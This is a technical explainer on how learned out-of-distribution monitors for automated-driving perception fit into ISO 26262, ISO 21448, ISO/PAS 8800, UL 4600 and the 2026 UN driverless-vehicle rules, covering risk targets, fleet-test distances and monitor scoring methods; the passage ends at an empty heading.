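# Certifying learned out-of-distribution monitors under road-vehicle safety standards

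## The standards, the monitor and the basic terms

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is a vehicle component that scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It runs beside the perception component, the trained software that turns camera, lidar or radar data into objects, lanes and free space. In a learned monitor, developers fit the scoring to recorded data instead of writing rules for what counts as unfamiliar. Under road-vehicle standards, manufacturers are expected to argue that the residual risk, which remains after safety measures are in place, is acceptable, including risk from situations that nobody foresaw. An OOD monitor seems useful for this argument, but it is less clear how much the argument can rely on it, because no monitor is guaranteed to outperform random alarms on every kind of unfamiliar input.

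### From camera frame to fallback

In a hypothetical case, a car drives itself through a town at 40 km/h, using a front camera and a pedestrian detector. A person in an inflatable dinosaur costume steps off the kerb. The detector's training data contain many people, none in costume. The camera works and the software runs as written, but the detector reports that the road is clear.

The same frame also goes to the monitor, which computes an unfamiliarity score of 0.83, above the threshold of 0.70, and raises an alarm. The alarm can help the pedestrian only by starting a fallback, in which the vehicle slows down, hands over to a driver or stops safely. At 40 km/h, the car travels about 11 metres in each second this takes.

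ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any fault, defines fallback to include a response to a detected weakness in the function (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). The response may end in a "minimal risk condition", a vehicle state that reduces risk when the trip cannot go on. Who carries out the fallback depends on the level of driving automation, usually rated from 0 (none) to 5 (full). It is the driver at levels 1 and 2, a user who must be ready to take over at level 3, and the system at levels 4 and 5. The same alarm from the same monitor can therefore protect one vehicle well and another badly.

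The chain can fail at several points. The score may stay under the threshold, the alarm may come too late, or the fallback may itself cause harm, for example if the car brakes hard with a van close behind.

An OOD input is one drawn from a distribution other than the one that produced the development data. The perception component may still handle such an input correctly. For example, the detector might recognise a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume from the legs and gait. It might also miss an ordinary pedestrian in a dark coat, even though its training set contains many similar examples. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to flag the dark coat, though missing this pedestrian is just as dangerous. The perception errors that matter for safety are those that would lead to hazardous vehicle behaviour if nothing intervened, and they overlap only partly with OOD inputs.

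The abbreviation OOD is also easy to confuse with ODD, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the driving function is designed to operate. A pedestrian in costume on a dry street at noon is inside the ODD of a town-driving function but outside the development distribution. Heavy snow can be excluded from the ODD even though it appears in thousands of training images. Checking that the car is still within its ODD therefore does not replace an OOD monitor.

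### What each standard covers

Four documents matter most. ISO 26262, first issued in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety, which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The standard applies to a broken camera connector or a coding error that drops every tenth frame, but not to the dinosaur case, in which nothing malfunctioned. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft for the next edition, explicitly excludes the "nominal performance" of such systems, which is what failed at the kerb.

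ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain even when every part works. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", which are of two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers asked for, as when a specification omits an uncommon road sign and the system cannot process it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor's short range. Failure to detect a person in a dinosaur costume would be an insufficiency of specification if the specification never required detection of people in costume, or a performance insufficiency if it required detection of all people.

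An insufficiency does harm only when something in the scene activates it. ISO calls this a triggering condition, meaning a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Its example is an emergency braking system on a highway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. In the town case, the costume is the triggering condition. ISO names machine learning as a technology for which such causes are particularly relevant, and it assigns the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. If an attacker sticks a pattern on a wall to blind the detector, the image may be as unfamiliar as the costume, but the hazard is a cybersecurity matter and falls under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

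People often confuse the two standards, but they require different evidence about a monitor. ISO 26262 covers functional safety in the strict sense, while ISO 21448 requires an argument about the residual risk in unknown scenarios. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarizes ISO 21448 as requiring a manufacturer's verification and validation results to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria, the stated conditions under which residual risk counts as not unreasonable. A supplier who shows that a monitor's code satisfies ISO 26262 has shown that the monitor computes its score as designed, but whether the score rises for an unfamiliar object, such as a dinosaur, is a question under ISO 21448.

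According to ISO, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with departures from it, so its measures do not cover a function that is unsafe when it works as intended. This is ISO's reply to the objection that a gap in the training data is a systematic fault and therefore falls under ISO 26262, though ISO accepts that the gap can be read that way.

The confusion has practical consequences. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a level 2 feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on roads that perception software judges suitable. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, a functional-safety analysis gave unintended activation the lowest hazard rating, which carries no safety integrity level. A parallel SOTIF analysis found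 a hazard that could cause severe injuries and that drivers could usually, but not always, control. This hazard could arise without any part failing, if the software judged an unsuitable road suitable. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed, but did not calculate, that the resulting risk exceeded the acceptance criterion. Their example therefore shows that a feature can have such a hazard despite a low functional-safety rating, but not how large the risk is.

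The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses AI directly. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less settled than a full international standard. It tailors and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI elements, and it covers AI used for the driving function itself or as a safety mechanism. A learned monitor whose alarm triggers a fallback fits the second use. The document does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which is done at vehicle level. ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk, because applications vary widely and the technology changes fast. The document therefore concentrates on principles for an assurance argument that each project must build for itself.

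UL 4600, published by UL Standards & Engagement, covers autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It evaluates them through a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, according to the publisher's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Clause 1.6 of the standard's text, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as necessary but says they may not be sufficient for an acceptable safety case. Design teams are expected to add items that suit their own product.

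How the documents fit together is partly unsettled. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, find that the three ISO documents complement each other but give little guidance on using them together. They propose a common life cycle that uses OOD detection both in testing and as a measure during operation. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) rates ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for levels 3 to 5. Since ISO 21448 expressly applies to levels 1 to 5, the objection must be that a highly automated vehicle needs a wider safety argument than the two standards provide.

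All three ISO documents are under revision. The next edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* has been at the working-draft stage since 3 July 2026, and the draft of ISO 26262's Part 8 has a ballot date of 14 October 2026. On 7 October 2026 ISO added *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* to its work programme as part of a planned ISO 8800 series, and it has registered a second part on general requirements. For now manufacturers work with the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, the 2022 edition of *Safety of the intended functionality* and the 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800.

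### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers have identified the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. The area numbers 2 and 3 appear in the contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft that preceded the published standard, and engineers still use all four numbers.

| Area | Identified by the developers? | Hazardous? | Example for the pedestrian detector |
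|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | No | A pedestrian in daylight, whom the detector finds |
| 2 | Known | Yes | A pedestrian against low sun, whom the detector missed in tests |
| 3 | Unknown | Yes | The costumed pedestrian, whom nobody considered and the detector misses |
| 4 | Unknown | No | An oddly painted lorry that nobody considered and the detector handles well |

Scenarios move between areas during development. If a test drive reveals the costume problem, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and retraining the detector may then move it to area 1. Developers can only estimate the risk from the scenarios that remain in area 3, because those are by definition unknown.

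"Unknown" in this scheme means unknown to the developers, whereas an input is OOD if it is unlike the training data. A team may know that people wear costumes but have no images of them, in which case the scenario is known and the input is OOD. A pedestrian, a parked van and a wet road can also each be common in the training data, while an arrangement of them that nobody thought of leads the detector to a fatal miss. That scenario belongs to area 3, yet the monitor may not flag any frame of it. An OOD monitor can help with the part of area 3 that looks unlike the training data. A manufacturer who claims that it covers all of area 3 needs evidence about the rest.

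### Detection rate, false alarm rate, chance level and AUROC

To measure a monitor, testers need familiar inputs and a specified distribution of unfamiliar ones, called an out-distribution. An example is "street scenes with people in full-body costumes". The detection rate is the share of inputs from the out-distribution on which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs on which it does so. The counts below are invented and are for one monitor at four thresholds.

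| Threshold | Alarms on 200 unfamiliar frames | Alarms on 1,000 familiar frames | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 120 | 50 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 200 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 190 | 500 | 95% | 50% |

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a monitor that raises an alarm on every frame detects every unfamiliar one. The detection rate should be compared with the chance level, which equals the false alarm rate because random alarms would detect that share of unfamiliar frames. At the threshold of 0.7, the monitor caught 120 of the 200 unfamiliar frames, while random alarms on 5% of all frames would catch about 10.

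The AUROC summarizes the table in one number, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate over all thresholds. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. It also equals the probability that a randomly drawn unfamiliar frame scores higher than a randomly drawn familiar one, with ties counted as half. Connecting the table's four points with straight lines, starting where both rates are 0% and ending where both are 100%, gives an AUROC of about 0.87.

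That figure makes the monitor look better than it is, because AUROC covers every threshold and a vehicle runs at only one. At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm every two seconds on average, which no driver or passenger would tolerate. Usable thresholds lie at the far left of the curve, but false alarm rates above 20% account for 0.75 of the 0.87 AUROC. Two monitors with equal AUROC can therefore differ widely at the thresholds a car could use.

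Every number in the table also applies only to costumes. At the same threshold of 0.7, the same monitor might raise an alarm on only 3% of frames with overturned lorries, which is below the chance level of 5%, and the costume counts do not rule this out.

### What "certifying" a monitor means

Certifying a monitor here means having an assessor or authority accept a safety case for a vehicle function that contains it, such as level 4 town driving within a given ODD. In the safety case, the monitor is one of several safety measures, with evidence for what its alarms and the fallback contribute.

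The standards' definitions support judging the function rather than the monitor alone. ISO defines the intended functionality and the hazard at vehicle level, and a UL 4600 safety case covers a product in a particular application and environment. A monitor has no residual risk of its own that could be judged acceptable. The table's 60% detection rate may be ample for a slow shuttle that can stop within two metres, but close to worthless for a motorway car whose only fallback is a driver who needs ten seconds to take over.

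A supplier can still develop a monitor before any vehicle for it exists. ISO 21448 has a subclause on elements "out of context", the industry's term for parts that a supplier builds on assumptions about the system around them. Under any scheme, a certificate for such a monitor alone could cover the development process and measured detection rates on named out-distributions. The vehicle manufacturer would still have to show that the supplier's assumptions hold in the actual car, including that it has the assumed camera, drives on the assumed roads and has a fallback quick enough to use the alarm.

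## How the standards turn unknown situations into a risk target

A manufacturer cannot test a scenario that nobody has thought of, but a test fleet can record how often a car does something dangerous, whatever the cause. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), under ISO 21448 manufacturers evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to prove that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The acceptance criterion defines "low enough". For each test method, the manufacturer also sets a validation target, the value the tests must reach for the manufacturer to argue that the criterion is met.

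### From hazard analysis to release

Once developers have specified the function (clause 5), they identify what the vehicle might do wrong (clause 6). In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system brakes with nothing in the way, and a car behind may run into the vehicle or an occupant may fall. For each hazard, the developers judge whether the people involved can generally control it and whether it would leave everyone unharmed. They drop a behaviour only if every hazard it can cause meets at least one of these conditions. A rear-end collision meets neither, so they keep unintended braking in the analysis, and the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion for it.

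This selection does not depend on how often people encounter the hazard. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, call this a regression from ISO 26262, under which analysts grade exposure as well as severity and controllability. They find no reason in the standard for the change. They also note that a hazard people can control "in general" may still injure someone occasionally.

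Under clause 7, developers search for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that activate them. They may conclude that safety is achievable if the residual risk is below the acceptance criteria and no known scenario puts specific road users at unreasonable risk. The second condition stops a manufacturer from offsetting a danger to wheelchair users, for example, against a gain for everyone else, but it applies only to known scenarios. If nobody has noticed that the detector misses wheelchair users, their risk is counted only as part of an average.

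If the developers find the risk too high, they modify the function under clause 8 by improving components, restricting the function or taking other measures. An OOD monitor with a fallback would be one such measure. After any modification, the process starts again from the specification, so developers who add a monitor must also analyse the hazards it introduces, including needless braking after a false alarm.

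Under clause 9, the manufacturer sets out a verification and validation strategy, choosing test methods and validation targets and justifying both. Testers then evaluate known hazardous scenarios under clause 10, both in individual components and in the whole vehicle. For unknown scenarios, clause 11 requires results showing that the residual risk meets the same acceptance criteria, and ISO recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. Reviewers examine this evidence under clause 12 and recommend for or against release. Clause 13 requires field monitoring after release, partly to check whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

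This process does not require a manufacturer to quantify risk. Putze and colleagues found that clauses 6, 7 and 9 all permit purely qualitative evaluation. They also found that ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and SOTIF depend on it. They propose "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", with hazard defined separately as a potential source of harm. But if a manufacturer states the criterion as a rate of harm, someone must estimate the residual risk as a rate too.

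### Four rationales for an acceptance criterion

ISO does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Civil aviation, by contrast, has a fixed limit for catastrophic failure conditions of fewer than one in a billion hours. ISO 21448 instead lists rationales from which a manufacturer can derive a criterion:

- Positive risk balance means that the function must prevent more harm than it causes.
- GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable one already in use.
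- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires developers to keep reducing the risk until further measures would be unreasonable.
- Minimum endogenous mortality starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die and allows a new technology to add only a small fraction to it.

The same car can satisfy one of these rationales and fail another. Suppose a robotaxi has half the fatal crash rate of human drivers, and an affordable extra sensor would halve it again. Without the sensor, the robotaxi satisfies a positive risk balance but fails ALARP. Betschinske and colleagues know of only one other rationale, "effectively no fleet incidents", which Stellet and colleagues proposed in 2023.

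The criterion can also set separate limits for light, severe and fatal injuries. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of a maximum crash rate for each severity class, perhaps expressed as the average distance between crashes.

### The driving distance for emergency braking

Annex C of ISO 21448 works through a criterion for emergency braking, under which the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance, because the system exists to prevent such collisions. The comparison is strict because needless braking often doesn't lead to a collision, but it is also lenient, since the system will not prevent every rear-end collision counted in its favour.

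The benchmark B is the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions:

B = M / A

M is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year, and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. ISO suggests an upper bound for M and a lower bound for A, which makes B longer and the criterion stricter. A safety factor κ₁, at least 1, tightens the criterion further. A second factor κ₂, below 1, adjusts for collisions in the statistics that followed justified braking. If κ₂ scales the collision count, the highest acceptable rate R of unintended braking is

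R = (κ₂ × A) / (κ₁ × M)

To turn R into a distance, ISO assumes that unintended braking follows a Poisson distribution. This means that events happen independently, never two at once, and at a constant average rate per kilometre. A system with rate R then completes d kilometres without any event with probability e^(−Rd). If a system at the limit is to pass by luck with a probability of at most α, the fleet must drive at least

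d = −ln(α) / R

without a single unintended braking. The confidence level is 1 − α. The figures below are for an invented country. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a car that does all the driving, with fatal crashes as the harm.

| | Emergency braking | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Event that the benchmark counts | Rear-end collision | Fatal crash |
| Distance per year, M | 500 billion km | 500 billion km |
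| Events per year, A | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| Benchmark, B | 1 million km | 200 million km |
| Factors | κ₁ = 1.6, κ₂ = 0.8 | κ₁ = 1.6 |
| Acceptable rate, R | 1 per 2 million km | 1 per 320 million km |
| Distance at 67% confidence | 2.2 million km | 355 million km |
| Distance at 99% confidence | 9.2 million km | 1.47 billion km |

Fifty test cars that each cover 44,000 km a year would finish the 2.2 million km for emergency braking in one year.

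The 67% is the confidence level in ISO's example, and it means that a system at the limit would pass one test in three. ISO requires a safety factor of at least 1 but sets no minimum confidence level. Raising the confidence level to 99% multiplies the required distance by about 4.2 on this formula (Betschinske and colleagues give 4.6). It also makes the test harder for good systems to pass. A system with half the acceptable event rate would complete the 9.2 million km required at 99% without an event only about 10% of the time.

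The system fails the test if a single event occurs. Depending on how severe the event was, the manufacturer must modify the system and begin a new test. The manufacturer may not keep driving until the average looks better, because that gives a bad system more chances to pass. Testers can allow one event if they say so beforehand, but the required distance at 99% confidence then rises from 9.2 to 13.3 million km.

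The fleet test can cover unknown scenarios because it counts events without requiring a list of their causes. If an unforeseen reflection makes the car brake, the event counts. However, the test covers such scenarios properly only if these reflections are about as common on the test routes as on customers' routes. The Poisson assumption is also doubtful for learned perception, because events may not be independent. If the software misclassifies a billboard as a lorry, the car may brake every time it passes that billboard.

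### Why the distance becomes infeasible

For fatal crashes, the same fifty cars would need to drive for about 160 years for 67% confidence and 670 years for 99%, with no fatal crash and, strictly, no software change that could affect the result. Betschinske and colleagues, citing earlier calculations of this kind, conclude that a target derived this way is not feasible for higher automation. Showing that a machine is no worse than human drivers takes this long because human drivers cause so few deaths per kilometre.

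Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the distance. They found shortcomings in all of them and found no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads. They describe their ratings as subjective.

The simplest way to shorten the test is to accept less confidence, but doing so without a good reason could count as negligence. Sequential testing, in which testers check the evidence as it arrives and stop once it suffices, avoids a full restart after every event, but it seldom reduces the distance needed when no events occur. To finish in less than that distance at 99% confidence, testers would have to accept that even a system as good as they hoped to prove would fail the test more than 92% of the time.

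Bayesian statistics would let a manufacturer start from experience with earlier vehicles. But there is no standard method for converting that experience into a starting estimate, and a small software change can make that experience irrelevant. If the starting estimate favours no particular rate, the Bayesian calculation gives the same distance as ISO's formula.

Other approaches are designed to get more information from each kilometre. Testers could choose routes where hazardous situations are more likely and then correct the estimate for that choice, but Betschinske and colleagues found no worked example from road testing. Extreme value analysis extrapolates from near misses to collisions. Åsljung and colleagues used it to obtain collision estimates that agreed with traffic statistics, from far less driving than a zero-event test needs, but their results depended heavily on how they measured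 a near miss.

A team can also count a frequent precursor of the dangerous event. Suppose a braking system wrongly predicts a collision once every 10,000 km, and one wrong prediction in 200 leads to braking. The system then brakes unintentionally once every 2 million km. Because wrong predictions are frequent, testers can estimate their rate quickly. Estimating the fraction that leads to braking still takes many observations. Recordings from older vehicles can supply them only if the manufacturer shows that wrong predictions have the same distribution in the old and new data. If each of the two estimates has 99.5% confidence, the overall confidence is at least 99%.

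Replaying recorded drives through new software avoids a new test drive after each software change, but it does not work if the sensors change too. The supplier ZF claimed in 2021 to have a system that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details about it.

Researchers widely support scenario-based testing, in which engineers stage or simulate selected situations, but there is no accepted threshold for how much of the road environment a scenario catalogue must cover. Hauer and colleagues can estimate the probability that a set of driving data still lacks a scenario type of a given frequency. The estimate does not identify the missing scenario or show whether the car would handle it.

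Two more of the ten approaches break the criterion or the system into parts. A monitor needs the same kind of breakdown, because no one can test it directly against a fatal crash rate.

### From the vehicle to perception and its monitor

The breakdown usually starts by converting the acceptable rate of harm into an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour. In Annex C, the rate of harm is the rate of the hazardous behaviour multiplied by three probabilities: that it happens where it can do harm, that nobody controls the situation, and that the result is severe enough to count. For unintended braking, suppose a car follows closely in 20% of cases and its driver fails to stop in 25% of those. If every resulting collision counts, one unintended braking in 20 does harm. A limit of one collision per 2 million km then allows one unintended braking per 100,000 km, and the driving distance needed for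 99% confidence falls from 9.2 million km to about 460,000 km.

Putze and colleagues object to this shortcut on three grounds. Each probability should depend on all the earlier events in the chain, but in Annex C it depends only on the previous one. Several behaviours can cause the same harm, so their contributions have to be added. The probabilities also depend on the system, although Annex C takes them as known from field data. In their example, plates of ice fall from a lorry onto an automated car. A car that works only in traffic jams, or prefers motorways, will follow lorries more often than other cars, so its manufacturer cannot use the exposure figure from general traffic.

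They replace the product with an upper bound on the probability of harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour and E a hazardous event, and the sum runs over all combinations that could lead to H. A monitor that raises an alarm in time lowers P(B | T), the probability that the condition leads to hazardous behaviour. The bound corrects the calculation for known scenarios, but Putze and colleagues state that it assumes harm arises only from combinations that developers have identified. The sum omits unknown triggering conditions, so the manufacturer has to reserve part of the criterion for them and support that part with other evidence.

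The target for the vehicle's behaviour is then used to set targets for its components. Suppose a car driving in town may continue towards an undetected pedestrian at most once per 10 million km, and tests suggest that its perception component fails to detect a pedestrian in this way once per million km. The monitor and fallback together must then stop at least nine in ten of these errors from leading to that behaviour, and more if needless fallbacks also cause harm. The target covers all hazardous perception errors, including missing a pedestrian in a dark coat, so a 90% detection rate on people in costume would not be enough to meet it.

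Redundancy can make the component targets easier to prove. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car as a black box, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

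The saving depends entirely on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for a first analysis. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 looks so unusual that all three sensors miss them. The true failure probability would then be about ten times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters would have only a 10% chance of including such a pedestrian. This worry is greatest for unfamiliar inputs, because engineers may have trained the software for all three sensors on recordings of the same streets.

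### What ISO/PAS 8800 takes as given

ISO/PAS 8800 applies once an AI component has a safety-relevant task. In the life cycle Abbaspour and colleagues describe, developers begin a safety argument and derive AI safety requirements. They then manage the data, develop the model, test it alone and within the larger system, and monitor it in use. Each safety requirement must be traceable to dataset requirements and back. If developers modify the AI system after release, someone must approve it again before it returns to operation.

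Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the derivation with software that checks whether a car is still within its operational design domain. Its output is much like an OOD monitor's, though it is not one. The software calculates a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score falls below 0.80, the car must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds. The software must also classify correctly at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If each of the five scores per second counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow an error every 20 seconds, so developers must first define what counts as a classification.

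Abbaspour and colleagues set a vehicle-level target of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so at most one false classification in 1,000 may lead to an undesired event. They propose measuring the risk in tests rather than deriving this fraction, and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high, for example by raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This could work for failures that show up in testing, but the risk from rare and unknown failures can't be measured this way. Each increase in the threshold also brings more needless requests for a safe state.

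Werling and colleagues read ISO/PAS 8800 as assuming that someone has already broken the vehicle-level criterion down into measurable requirements, such as error rates, and assigned them to the AI component under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. They argue that this has not happened for level 3 and above. ISO 21448 suggests such a breakdown but is vague about how to do it, and it merely mentions essential methods such as stochastic simulation.

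The gap matters less at level 2. In a lane-keeping system, a simple limit on steering force prevents sudden movements that the driver could not correct, and the driver can usually handle the rest. A target of one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours may then be enough, and about 4,600 hours without a failure would show that the system meets this target at 99% confidence. At level 3 the driver is not watching the road, so perception has to meet much stricter limits.

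The objection is convincing as a criticism of the current standards. Putze and colleagues found the same weakness in ISO 21448, and Betschinske and colleagues found almost no detailed calculations of residual risk in the literature beyond a few distance formulas. Werling and colleagues have a stake, however, since they offer their own framework as the remedy. BMW's approval suggests that a manufacturer can overcome this weakness for slow motorway traffic, but outsiders cannot check how, because the published examples are less realistic for the sake of clarity, particularly in their numbers.

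### The regulatory position in October 2026

ISO is revising both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. For now, clause 11 of the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 still sets the requirement for unknown scenarios, and ISO 26262 has no equivalent.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a 2024 draft suggested that a level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as a current level 2 system. By the calculation above, that distance is too short to show that the rate of fatal crashes is acceptable. A manufacturer who follows the suggestion must base most of the safety case on simulation, redundancy and other arguments.

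The largest change came in June 2026, when the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that one of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries with other certification regimes. Governments have six months to object to a new UN Regulation, so No. 185 is not yet in force.

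Neither text gives manufacturers a number to meet. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The law firm Sidley also found no single performance metric in the draft, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

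The rules address unknown situations indirectly. Manufacturers must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk, and according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), regulators will audit whether the scenario analysis covers "reasonably foreseeable conditions". An unusual condition, such as a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, is easy to call foreseeable once someone has thought of it. For conditions that nobody foresaw, the manufacturer has only the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk and the duty to report serious occurrences once vehicles are on the road.

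Much will depend on a guidance document that was still in draft this spring, with a refined version due for a September session (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The engineering society SAE has proposed wording under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that the risk is unreasonable within the declared ODD (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). For a failure on unfamiliar inputs, frequency is the figure a manufacturer is least likely to have.

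The law already gives ISO 21448 some force. Putze and colleagues point out that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in the standard. Under Germany's regulation on autonomous vehicles, compliance with ISO 21448 is sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. The EU also has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026.

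## How a learned monitor flags unfamiliar inputs

Whether an OOD monitor raises an alarm depends on what data it reads, how it computes its score, where developers set the threshold and how it combines successive frames. Developers can change each of these separately, so two monitors that compute their scores the same way can behave very differently in a car.

### What the monitor reads

A monitor can read the raw sensor data, the perception component's features or its outputs. Features are the numbers a neural network computes between the input image and the result. For its output, the network first computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

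Reading features or outputs takes little extra computation, because the perception component already produces them. However, the monitor then can't detect differences between inputs that those features or outputs don't capture. If a detector computes the same features for a costumed pedestrian as for an empty road, no score based on those features can separate the two.

A monitor with its own feature extractor avoids this dependence, but the car has to run a second network. It also suits a manufacturer that buys its perception software, because the inner layers may be inaccessible (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*). Monitoring images alone is not enough, because if a camera freezes and keeps sending the same clear street, every frame looks familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI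 and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends that monitors also cover contextual data, the data flow and the model's latency.

### The main families of score

For an input x, let z be its features, f₁ to f_K the logits for the K known classes, and p₁ to p_K the softmax probabilities. In the table, a higher score means a less familiar input, although some papers reverse the sign.

| Family | Score |
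|---|---|
| Output confidence | 1 − max p_k, or the entropy H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(f_k) |
| Mahalanobis distance | min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c) |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance from z to the m-th closest training feature |
| Density | −log p(x), from a model of the training data |
| Reconstruction | ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the model's copy of x |
| Ensemble disagreement | H(average p) − average H(p), over several networks |
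| Activation pattern | Fewest neurons in which the on/off pattern differs from a stored one |
| Density over pretrained features | −log p(v), where v comes from a separate, broadly trained vision model |

Output confidence falls when the network's output is split between known classes, so a monitor based on it misses unfamiliar inputs that the network confidently misclassifies. In segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, such a monitor also raises many false alarms because uncertainty is high along the edges of ordinary objects, according to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025). The energy score also reflects the size of the logits, but an unfamiliar object can produce large logits too.

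For the Mahalanobis distance, developers compute the average feature μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix S describing how widely the features spread in each direction. A deviation from the average increases the distance more in directions where familiar data vary little. The nearest-neighbour score requires no assumption about the shape of the data, but the car must search a store of training features for every input. Both scores fail if the network produces features for an unfamiliar object that resemble those of familiar objects.

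Density models estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution. A common type is the normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps the data to a bell-shaped distribution so that developers can compute the density exactly. However, density models sometimes rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. Reconstruction models compress an input and rebuild it, and developers assume they will rebuild unfamiliar things badly. But these models can rebuild a plain unfamiliar object well and blur familiar foliage.

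An ensemble is several networks trained separately, and its score rises when they disagree. Networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, which keeps the score low. An activation-pattern monitor stores which neurons in a chosen layer were active for each training input, and flags inputs that produce a new pattern. With 40 neurons there are about a trillion possible patterns, so even familiar inputs often produce a new one. Letting patterns differ more from the stored ones reduces these false alarms but also lets more unfamiliar inputs through.

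The most recent family of methods takes features from a large vision model that a third party trained on varied images, and fits a density model to the features of the driving data. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas et al., 2026) fits one normalizing flow to each of three sets of features from such models. Each flow estimates the density of a feature under every known class, and the method averages these densities, weighted by how common each class is. It then sums the three results and averages the score over each object that a segmentation model outlines.

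Delić and colleagues also reduce false alarms by giving the lowest score in the image to everything the segmentation model identifies as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. But if that model mistakes a grey mattress for part of the road, the monitor cannot flag it, however unfamiliar its features are.

### A score worked by hand

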